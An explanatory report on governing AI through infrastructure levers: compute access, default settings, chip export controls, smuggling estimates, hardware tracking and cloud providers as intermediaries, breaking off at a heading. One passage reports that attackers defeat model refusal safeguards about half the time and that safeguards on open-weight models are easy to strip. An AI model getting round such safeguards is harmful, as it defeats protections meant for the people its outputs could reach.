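# Governing AI deployment through compute access, default settings and deployment architecture

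## What an infrastructure-level lever is

AI governance means steering how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, contracts, company policies, technical standards and professional custom. Much of it is meant to influence people's judgement, through professional codes of ethics for developers, employer training and product warnings. Other measures instead change the conditions under which people can use AI: who can buy or rent computing power, how a product behaves by default, whose computers a model runs on and who can switch it off.

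An infrastructure-level lever changes the material or institutional arrangements that AI use depends on, so it works without first persuading the people whose conduct it targets. An essay in the online magazine Cato Unbound makes the same distinction with roads. A town can ask drivers to slow down by posting a limit of 25 miles an hour, or it can build speed bumps, which slow all drivers, including those driving ambulances, whatever they think of the limit.

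### Models, weights and the machines they run on

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most current models learn to do this from data. During training, computers run the model over many examples and repeatedly adjust its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the numbers that represent the strength of connection between nodes in the model's network. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests. Training and inference both need compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

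Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on suitable hardware, so control over its use depends largely on where the weights are. The provider of a hosted model keeps them on computers it controls, and users reach the model over a network without holding a copy. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the capability.

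An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, such as opening files, running programs or sending messages. An agent can act on its own errors, whereas a chatbot's errors usually do harm only once a person acts on them. Developers therefore often confine agents to a sandbox, a computing environment that limits which files, networks and tools a program can reach.

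Three more terms describe the arrangements around a model. A default is the setting that applies unless someone changes it. Deployment architecture covers where a model runs, which systems requests pass through, what the model can access and who can stop it. A gatekeeper is a firm or public body that controls an arrangement many users depend on.

### Law, norms, markets and architecture

*The Law of the Horse* (1999), by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, gives the best-known account of how built things govern conduct. It distinguishes four constraints on behaviour. Law constrains people through the threat of punishment, norms through the community's disapproval, and markets through price. The fourth is architecture, the physical world as people find it, including what others have built, such as a wall or a highway that cuts one neighbourhood off from the next. Online, the equivalent is code,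 the software and hardware that determine whether a visitor needs a password or whether a purchase leaves a trace.

The timing of a constraint matters most here. Courts and disapproving neighbours punish people after they act, although people also absorb norms in advance. Price and architecture constrain people at the moment they act. Lessig's example is a brick wall, which physically stops people from passing. A constraint of this kind can work even on people who have never heard of the rule or who think it foolish.

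Lessig also showed that law can act on the other three constraints. A government that wants less smoking can ban it, tax cigarettes, pay for an advertising campaign, or make manufacturers reduce the nicotine. The ban constrains smokers directly through law, while the tax works through price, the campaign through norms, and the nicotine limit through the design of the cigarette.

The lever is whatever changes, such as nicotine content, and the instrument is whatever changes it, whether a statute, a contract or a company's own decision. The US Food and Drug Administration issued tobacco rules in 1996, but a federal appeals court held in 1998 that the agency had no jurisdiction over tobacco products as customarily marketed. The ruling took away the agency's instrument but did not change how effective nicotine content was as a lever. Similarly, an AI chip maker may turn a buyer away because a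 statute forbids the sale, because a supplier's contract does, or because its own directors decide against it. The buyer goes without chips in every case, but where it can appeal and how long the refusal is likely to last depend on the instrument.

Lessig's proposal for keeping pornography from children shows how a lever and an instrument can work together. A statute would require browser manufacturers to offer a "kids-mode" that signals to websites that the user is a minor and takes a password to leave. Websites would have to block that user from material harmful to minors. The legal duties would fall on the browser makers and websites rather than the child, and Lessig described a market in which two companies produced 90 percent of browsers.

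*Demystifying Lessig* (Mayer-Schonberger, 2008) attacked the scheme's core argument, starting with the role Lessig gave to markets. Markets are certainly the hardest of the four categories to separate from the rest, since a price depends on property and contract law, as Lessig himself noted. For this report, the four categories matter less than whether a measure needs someone's agreement to take effect.

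### What infrastructure studies add

Infrastructure often differs from one person to the next, unlike Lessig's wall, which is the same for everyone who meets it. *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996) gives the example of a water system. A cook treats it as background to making dinner, a plumber as the job itself, and a city planner as a variable in a calculation. A blind person without a Braille terminal cannot communicate over the internet, however well the cables work. The paper concludes that infrastructure is a relation between an arrangement and somebody's practice, so the useful question is when, and for whom, something is infrastructure.

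They listed eight features of infrastructure. It sits inside other structures and arrangements. People use it without having to assemble it for each task. It reaches beyond a single event or site. Newcomers learn it as they join a group, and the group's habits shape it and are shaped by it. It embodies standards, it grows on an installed base of older equipment and customs, and people notice it mainly when it breaks.

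Star and Ruhleder's own case, the Worm Community System, was a failure. It was custom software for some 1,400 biologists who study *C. elegans*, a microscopic worm. They interviewed more than 100 of these biologists and watched work in 25 laboratories. Most of those they asked said they liked the system, but most had not signed on. Many used the young World Wide Web instead. The system's managers could have rewritten its rules and changed almost nobody's research, because control over a system gives influence only over practices that depend on it.

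New systems inherit the routes and limits of the installed base, the systems already in place. In Star and Ruhleder's example, optical fibres run along old railway lines. A regulator who wants to change an arrangement after millions of people have built on it will have to deal with what those people have already invested, as well as the engineering.

Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, applies this reasoning to AI. A system has become infrastructural when other actors organise their practices around it, when taking part requires access to it, and when replacing it would cause significant disruption. By these criteria, the same model could be infrastructure for a software company that runs every product on it but not for a person who asks it for recipes.

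Once people depend on an arrangement, others see ways to use that dependence. *Governance by Infrastructure* (DeNardis and Musiani, 2014) described a shift on the internet from governance of infrastructure to governance by infrastructure, in which political and private bodies had begun to use technical systems for purposes they were not originally designed for, including surveillance and censorship.

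### One firm and its client records

Suppose an accountancy firm learns that its staff paste client records into a public chatbot to draft letters faster. The text goes to the provider's computers, and the firm has no contract that limits what happens to it there. This kind of sharing seems to be common. The National Cybersecurity Alliance and CybSafe polled 6,500 people in seven countries for their 2025–2026 survey, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that 43 percent admitted sharing sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. They named client data among the material shared.

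The firm could start with a course on confidentiality. In the same survey 58 percent of the people who used AI tools had received no training on security or privacy risks, so there is room for one. But the survey did not test whether training changes what people do. A course works through belief and memory, and it has to work again every time an employee with a deadline opens the chatbot. (How much weight policy should put on individual choices at all is a dispute of its own.)

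A warning is persuasion delivered closer to the act. The firm's technicians could make the chatbot's page open with a message telling employees not to enter client data. This changes the software, but the message works only if employees decide to follow it. An employee who dismisses it can still paste anything she could paste before.

A changed default is the first of these measures to qualify as a lever. The firm buys access to a hosted model under a contract that forbids the provider to keep the text or train on it, and sets the assistant button in every office browser to open that model. Employees can still reach the public chatbot by typing its address, but those who press the button now send their records to the contracted service without anyone having to persuade them. How many people keep a default varies a good deal from case to case. For employees who press the button, the default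 resolves any concern about what the public provider might do with client records, but it doesn't keep those records inside the firm, because staff are still pasting them into a chatbot.

The next control is a filtering gateway, a server through which all outgoing office traffic passes. It compares the text with patterns such as account numbers or names on the client list and blocks whatever matches. Infosecurity Magazine reported in June 2026 that Zscaler, a security company that sells such filters, had identified over 410 million violations of data-loss rules related to ChatGPT. That figure counts tripped rules, so it doesn't show how many matches were harmless or how many real records went through unmatched. Employees can also get around the filters. The network company Akamai found that nearly half of workplace AI interactions ran through personal accounts, and that copying and pasting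 gets past older filters built to inspect files.

Finally, the firm can remove access and block the chatbot's address on every office machine. This stops pasting on those machines, but it also stops everything else people did with the chatbot, including drafting letters that contained no client data. A determined employee can still photograph the screen with a phone.

The employee knows for certain which text is a client record. The course and the warning leave the decision to her, so they rely on her to care. The filter estimates this from patterns, and the block does not distinguish at all. As the firm moves from persuasion towards removal, it gains reliability but loses precision, which is how well a lever separates the uses it is meant to stop from those it is not. Over-blocking means stopping legitimate uses, like the harmless letters, along with the targeted ones. Leakage means targeted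 use that continues by another route, like the phone.

The firm may also have picked the wrong arrangement. Pasting depends on the client database as well as the chatbot, and the firm controls the database completely. If its technicians disable copying there, staff cannot paste client data into any chatbot, on any account, but they also cannot copy a client's address onto an envelope.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

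A default that nobody notices still counts as a lever. It fits Star and Ruhleder's account of infrastructure, which people use without attending to it and discover when something goes wrong. It also meets the test of working without persuasion about as fully as any measure could. However, people can't consent to a default they don't notice, a point Lessig made about online tracking. A shopper would notice a guard who wrote down her name and followed her through the aisles, and could decide to leave, whereas a visitor to a website doesn't see the tracking and so has no decision to make. This lack of consent is a drawback to weigh when considering an unnoticed default as a lever.

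A rise in the price of computing power is a less clear case of a lever, because it leaves every option open and works by making people reconsider. It still counts because it applies at the moment of use, even to people who disagree with the reason for it. The instrument is a tax or a supplier's decision. A fine for misuse doesn't count, because it comes after the act and deters only people who expect to be caught. Price is a crude lever because it sorts uses by what the user can afford, which has little to do with whether they are harmful.

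Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which withholds the answer without having to persuade the user of anything. In a hosted model, this training is an infrastructure-level lever, though an imperfect one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found, in its second key update, that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. The same training is a weaker lever in an open-weight model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, safeguards on released weights are relatively easy to remove, and careful filtering of the training data is currently the hardest to strip out. Refusal in a downloaded model therefore works like a default setting, which stays in force until someone who has the weights changes it. How firmly refusal training holds depends on the deployment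 architecture.

Whether a label on AI-made content is a lever depends on what a website does with it. The label may be a watermark, which is a pattern embedded in the image or text, or metadata, which is information that travels with a file and can record that a machine made it. Either kind is a lever if the website's software reads it and refuses the upload. If the website only displays the label and leaves readers to draw conclusions, the measure works by informing people and, like the warning on the chatbot page, is not a lever.

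### Five conditions

When is such a lever worth using? Lawyers have faced a version of the question for decades. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, recounts a test that the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman proposed in 1986 for penalising third parties, such as lawyers and accountants, who fail to withhold their help from wrongdoers. Kraakman asked for serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter, and for a lack of private incentives to stop it. He wanted gatekeepers who can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer's preferences and alternatives, and whom legal rules can lead to detect it at reasonable cost. He also counted the costs to innocent third parties. Adapted to AI, and with Star and Ruhleder's point about dependence put first, the case for an infrastructure-level lever comes to five conditions:

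1. The conduct depends on the arrangement.
2. An identifiable gatekeeper controls the arrangement.
3. The gatekeeper can tell targeted uses from legitimate ones.
4. Avoiding the lever is costly.
5. The gain outweighs the side effects and the power that the lever creates.

Users did not depend on the Worm Community System. AI developers seem to depend much more on computing power. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, note that training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which nobody can acquire or use inconspicuously. This dependence can fade, however, because better algorithms and hardware keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability.

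A gatekeeper can be enlisted only where one exists. The browser makers Lessig discusses would have qualified, as would the few firms that dominate chip design and manufacture. By contrast, Zittrain observes that the US Supreme Court's 2005 ruling against the file-sharing software company Grokster had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software, since the newest networks often had no central service left to shut down. Even where a gatekeeper exists, it may make its money from the conduct it is supposed to stop.

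Many levers seem weakest at telling uses apart. Lessig observed that a shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, while a website receives identical requests from children and adults. Compute has a similar problem. Heim and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. A rule strict enough to catch a dangerous specialised model of that size would also catch a great many harmless ones. Kraakman distinguishes bouncers, who turn people away on simple criteria, from chaperones, who have a continuing relationship with the client and can judge conduct as it unfolds. A chip seller with a list of forbidden buyers can act as a bouncer, while the provider of a hosted model is at least in a position to act as a chaperone. But a gatekeeper usually gains precision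 by looking more closely at what people are doing, which reduces those people's privacy.

An infrastructure-level lever only has to make avoidance hard enough to change what most people do. In the accountancy firm, an employee can get around it in a few seconds with a phone. Between states, avoidance can require an undersea cable. *Infrastructural power* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025) describes how Brazil sped up the building of a direct link to Europe, with financial support from the EU, after the 2013 revelations that US intelligence was intercepting its traffic at American cable landing points. Few actors could afford to do that, but those with enough money or determination to avoid a lever may be the ones it was meant for.

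The last condition requires weighing everything found under the others, including the over-blocked letters, the lost privacy and the fact that a lighter measure might have been enough. Power must be weighed too. Heim and colleagues, who favour using compute as a lever, warn that centralised control over it invites abuse by regulators, governments and companies. Firms that act as enforcers raise the same worry on a smaller scale, and the article *The New Gatekeepers* warns that a badly designed scheme of this kind creates an "expansive area of unaccountable authority". A sceptic can fairly reply that nobody can do this weighing in advance, because whoever controls the lever in ten years may use it for something its builders never considered.

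## Controlling who can buy AI chips

AI chips are processors built for the repetitive arithmetic of training and running AI models. Whoever controls their sale controls much of the supply of compute, and the US government has used this control to restrict China's access since October 2022. Few other AI governance tools have been in use for as long or have as many people trying to get around them.

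### Why chips look governable

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) bases the case for governing compute on three properties that earlier writers had identified. Compute is detectable because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable because a seller can refuse a buyer, and quantifiable because people can count operations. Excluding buyers is easier because very few firms can make the best chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the circuits.

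Data centres are easier to detect than chips. A power meter shows a large load, though Ansari notes that it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and that nobody has published false positive rates. A meter also cannot detect chips in transit. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* relays The Information's account of how dealers exploited this gap. They allegedly let Nvidia or its partners install and test servers in Southeast Asia, then took the machines apart, moved them through customs under false pretences and rebuilt them in China. They reportedly preferred servers with eight chips, which are easier to carry. Nvidia said it had no evidence of sites being used this way.

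Export controls exclude buyers most reliably at the first sale. After that, anyone can resell these valuable chips, and selling smuggled ones is not illegal inside China. The controls are also imprecise because they depend on the buyer's country and the chip's speed, so a Chinese hospital is refused the same chips as a Chinese weapons laboratory.

US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 8,000. Analysts often convert these figures into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same arithmetic performance. Neither measure includes how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, which matters a great deal for inference, and Nvidia designed a very successful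 product to take advantage of this omission.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The first rules, in October 2022, restricted chips that combined high arithmetic performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections but kept the arithmetic performance, and sold the resulting chips to China as the A800 and H800. The Commerce Department closed this loophole a year later by limiting arithmetic performance much more strictly. Nvidia then released the H20, which had about 15 percent of the arithmetic performance of the contemporary H200 but unusually fast memory. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates what China bought legally at each stage.

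| Nvidia chip | Main period of legal sale | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving users, so the last row understates what China got.

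In April 2025 the Commerce Department required licences for the H20 too. It relented in July, and then China restricted H20 imports. On December 8, 2025 the Trump administration announced it would allow sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had approved for China. According to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the decision came partly from fear that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, was becoming a serious competitor. The government would take 25 percent of the proceeds, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Sellers also had to show that the exports would not reduce supply to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

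Officials had justified the control on security grounds. A little over three years later, the 25 percent fee made it a source of revenue through the same licensing power. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block individual licences.

Few H200s seem to have reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* described the shipments as being in regulatory limbo. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by its latest earnings call. The next generation, Blackwell, has stayed off limits throughout.

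### What a shortage does to deployment

A developer with half the chips it wants can still train a model by taking roughly twice as long. Inference can't be spread out in the same way, because customers arrive every day and expect answers within seconds, so a chip shortage limits how many people can use the model.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, shows the scale. NVIDIA lists it at 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for each token, the fragment of a word that a model produces at one step. Each active weight needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so one token costs about 98 billion operations. An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. For 10,000 of them:

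- Theoretical ceiling: 10,000 × 2,000 trillion ÷ 98 billion ≈ 200 million tokens a second.
- At 10 percent of the ceiling, since chips spend much of their time waiting for memory: 20 million tokens a second.
- At 50 tokens a second for each user: 400,000 people served at the same moment.
- If one customer in 100 is waiting for an answer at the busiest time: 40 million customers.

The 10 percent and the one in 100 are assumptions, and the result changes in proportion to each. The calculation also leaves out the computation needed to read users' prompts. But it shows why agents make a shortage worse. An agent that works without pause uses computing capacity all day, so the same 10,000 chips that serve 40 million occasional users could run only 400,000 agents.

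Running the model also requires a minimum number of chips, because all 1.6 trillion weights have to fit in memory, which takes 800 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 H20s for running its Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* reported that Moonshot soon ran out of capacity to serve that model and put subscribers on a waiting list. Moonshot then released the weights, and other companies began to serve Kimi K3 on their own machines. The shortage hurt Moonshot's business more than it limited access to its model.

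The generation of chip also matters. Nvidia advertises that a Blackwell system running DeepSeek-V4-Pro delivers 30 times the performance per watt of the H200 at similar response speeds. This is a vendor's figure for a favourable case, but if it is even roughly right, a Chinese provider that loses access to Blackwell loses more inference capacity than counting H100-equivalents would indicate.

### How many chips get through

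The most careful public estimate of AI chip smuggling into China is *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs. Nearly every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then be sold to a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total separately at each step.

To estimate how many chips were diverted, Epoch AI listed cases from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists had described. The cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, most of them from two cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported about 111,000 more that seem to be missing from its data centres. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Epoch AI lowered the total to allow for allegations that might be false or chips that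 never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

For resale, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each one handles. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, and the model uses a range of 38 to 150 for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025. Each dealer might sell about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. With chips bought without dealers added, this method gave a median of 700,000 chips.

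Epoch AI combined the two into a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China and about 3 percent of the world's.

Most of the width of the range comes from uncertainty about the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI put that share between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent. If investigators have found 100,000 chips, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and a million at 10 percent. Epoch AI based its central guess partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may or may not resemble chip smuggling. The two methods roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but less so because several cases appear on both lists.

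Other published figures need to be used with care. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* credits Epoch AI with an estimate that about two million chips were brought in by deceptive routes in 2024 and 2025, but the April report's median for those years is 466,000.

Customs records can reveal possible chip smuggling even when no one is caught. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of trade between the two countries, as Barik reported in The Indian Express. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $600 million leaving for China. The quantities roughly matched, so the gap in value is what one would expect if exporters declared AI servers as ordinary computers. The gap could represent around 150,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI cautioned that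 customs data alone cannot prove smuggling. The suspicious trade fell sharply after Malaysia began requiring export permits for advanced AI chips in July 2025, so either the permits worked or the smugglers changed route.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, documented the routes in more detail. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, as part of larger contracts through uncredentialed companies. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These amounts are tiny compared with Epoch AI's billions. They are good evidence of who buys restricted chips and how, but weak evidence of the total volume.

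Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service large clusters of them. These obstacles might deter a university laboratory, but probably not a company backed by billions of dollars.

### Blackwell traces in Chinese models

In November 2026 Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, found a way to identify chips from a model's published weights. It examined six models released since April: DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. All six carried marks of Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same four companies carried marks of Hopper chips, the previous generation.

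The method relies on the random numbers that a developer fills a model with before training. Software generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the chip splits the job among its processor units. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, Hopper chips have 132 units and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, depending on the version. The same seed therefore puts the same numbers in different places on different chips. Training overwrites most of these numbers, but some remain, for example in the weights for words that never appeared in the training data. DePue tried about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout to see which reproduced the remaining numbers.

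iXBT's *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian account of the study, describes the tests on physical chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash exactly, down to the last bit, and an H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3 the result flipped: the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. The researchers also ran the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time.

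That is strong evidence about which chip generated the starting numbers. It does not prove that the same chips did the months of training that followed, although switching hardware straight afterwards would be odd. The Vanguard USA quotes the researchers as saying that their findings "do not establish where the chips were located" or whether anyone broke export law. Chinese companies can rent Blackwell chips in foreign data centres, which was generally legal when these models came out, though a November 2026 rule has begun to restrict it. The claim that DeepSeek's chips are in China rests on other evidence. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official who placed them in Inner Mongolia.

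The group estimated that five of the training runs together needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips, with a plausible range of 7,000 to 22,000. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese report from mid-November, no outside team had yet repeated all the tests on physical chips, though DePue had published code and said that unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked the results. The method may not stay useful for long, because it needs published weights and a developer who knows about it can scramble the starting numbers.

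DeepSeek's own account may be true. The company said it had optimised V4 for Huawei's chips, and reports followed that Huawei hardware was used for some of the training. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* points out that "training" covers several stages and that Huawei did not specify which it meant. The fingerprint comes from the very start of the first and most expensive stage.

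Some Chinese developers did not need Blackwell chips. Mahadik's *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* lists Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun among the developers whose models still show signs of Hopper chips.

### Whether the controls still bind

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) called hardware export controls futile, citing evidence that Tencent and other leading Chinese companies were using restricted chips. Later evidence suggests that even more restricted chips are getting through. But imperfect controls can still reduce the total number of chips available to Chinese companies, and that total limits how many people they can serve.

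China is well behind the United States in AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes for itself. ChinaTalk puts China's share at about an eighth of the world's supply, or 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but more than a third of that is in other countries, where Chinese firms use it remotely.

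China's domestic production will not close the gap soon. Somala (2026), in Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's expected output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much compute.

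Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, and has relied on foreign stockpiles and smuggling to get it. With only Chinese-made memory, its AI chip output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Its manufacturing partner also cannot buy the most advanced chip-printing machines, because export controls cover those as well. These machines are much harder to smuggle than servers and need regular service from their maker. The controls on equipment may matter more than the better-known controls on chips.

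Critics reply that refusing to sell chips gives Huawei a captive market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued this for years, with some merit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute after official Nvidia exports paused. Revenue from a captive market pays for research, but it doesn't supply the memory or machines Huawei lacks, and Somala expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

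The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in chips. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models, the kind that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish, trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months. Smuggled and rented chips partly explain why the gap is so small. Copying may also contribute. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, has accused Moonshot of extracting information from Anthropic's models to build Kimi K3. A developer needs only a few thousand good chips for a few months to train a strong model, and leaky controls let that many through, but serving a country takes far more. The controls therefore seem to limit how widely Chinese companies can deploy AI more than how good their best models are. It is harder to say how much of the compute gap would exist without the controls. IFP, a think tank that favours them, calculated that unrestricted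 H200 exports would cut the US advantage to anywhere from 6.7 to 1.2 times China's compute.

### Location checks and other hardware mechanisms

Diversion would be much harder to hide if sellers could tell where their chips were. One method uses the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a challenge and gets the correct answer within 5 milliseconds. The signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in China. A smuggler cannot make the chip seem closer than it is, because the answer can be delayed but not sped up. The check requires a secret key that nobody can copy out of the chip, since otherwise another machine in Singapore could answer for a chip that had been moved.

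The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether mandatory tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives had meanwhile told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the main bill, that the company could track its chips. Foster said they never put this in writing. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for government audits. This announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, although software that works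 with cooperative customers has not been shown to work against smugglers.

More ambitious mechanisms are further off. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative. A meter inside the chip that counts operations, and could stop the chip at a licensed limit, still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers built them for debugging and their readings can be tampered with. The delay matters because the approach assumes that a few friendly firms will still make the world's best chips when the mechanism is ready.

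The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Eastland reports that on December 3 the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Neither measure is law yet, but both will probably become law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

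The tracking requirement is looser than the debate about it suggests. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the March text lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspection of the buyer's premises. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that predictable inspections give the buyer time to move chips, and notes that nuclear inspectors come at short notice for this reason. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The requirement would apply to chips as they are exported or transferred, so it would do little about the hundreds of thousands that Epoch AI believes are already in China.

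## Controlling who can rent computing power

A company that cannot buy AI chips may still be able to rent them. Cloud providers sell access to the chips in their data centres, usually by the hour, and customers send their programs and data over a network. Chinese firms rent chips on a large scale. According to ChinaTalk's figures, they use over 900,000 H100-equivalents in other countries.

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, told the US Commerce Department that renting out chips is easier to govern than selling them because the provider keeps control of the chips. A provider can check who its customers are, meter their use and cut them off in the middle of a job, while a seller loses control at the first sale. A few exported chips matter little on their own, but a buyer can pool them with others in a cluster that no American official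 can inspect. Customers can't accumulate rented chips this way because their access ends with the contract.

### Cloud providers as regulatory intermediaries

Governments already make airlines check passengers' identities and banks block illicit transfers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed four roles of this kind for companies that provide compute:

- **Securer:** protects customers' model weights and data from theft.
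- **Record keeper:** notes who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace an incident to a real customer.
- **Verifier:** checks customers' identities and some facts about their work, such as whether a training run was large enough to need reporting.
- **Enforcer:** refuses or cuts off customers who break the rules.

Computing providers have mixed incentives. They want to keep thieves out, but they also earn money from suspicious customers. Some of the largest providers, such as Google and Meta, develop AI themselves, so they would be keeping records to check on their own staff.

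A verifier can use a customer's bill to see how many chips they rented and for how long, then multiply the chip-hours by the chip's speed to get an upper limit on the operations performed. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 70 million chip-hours. Few customers rent that much computing power, which is equivalent to running 30,000 chips for a little over three months.

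Usage patterns can help a computing provider distinguish training from inference. Training typically keeps a fixed block of chips running around the clock for weeks, with heavy traffic among the chips and little to the outside. A service that answers customers constantly exchanges small messages over the internet, and its load rises and falls with their waking hours. The provider can see these patterns from its power and network meters without opening a customer's files. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably develop methods to classify work this way, but they listed evasion as an unsolved problem. Training has also become harder to distinguish because developers now do much of it by having a model generate huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, and generating those answers looks a lot like inference. Meters also don't show what data a customer trains on or whether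 it ran a particular safety test.

### Know-your-customer checks

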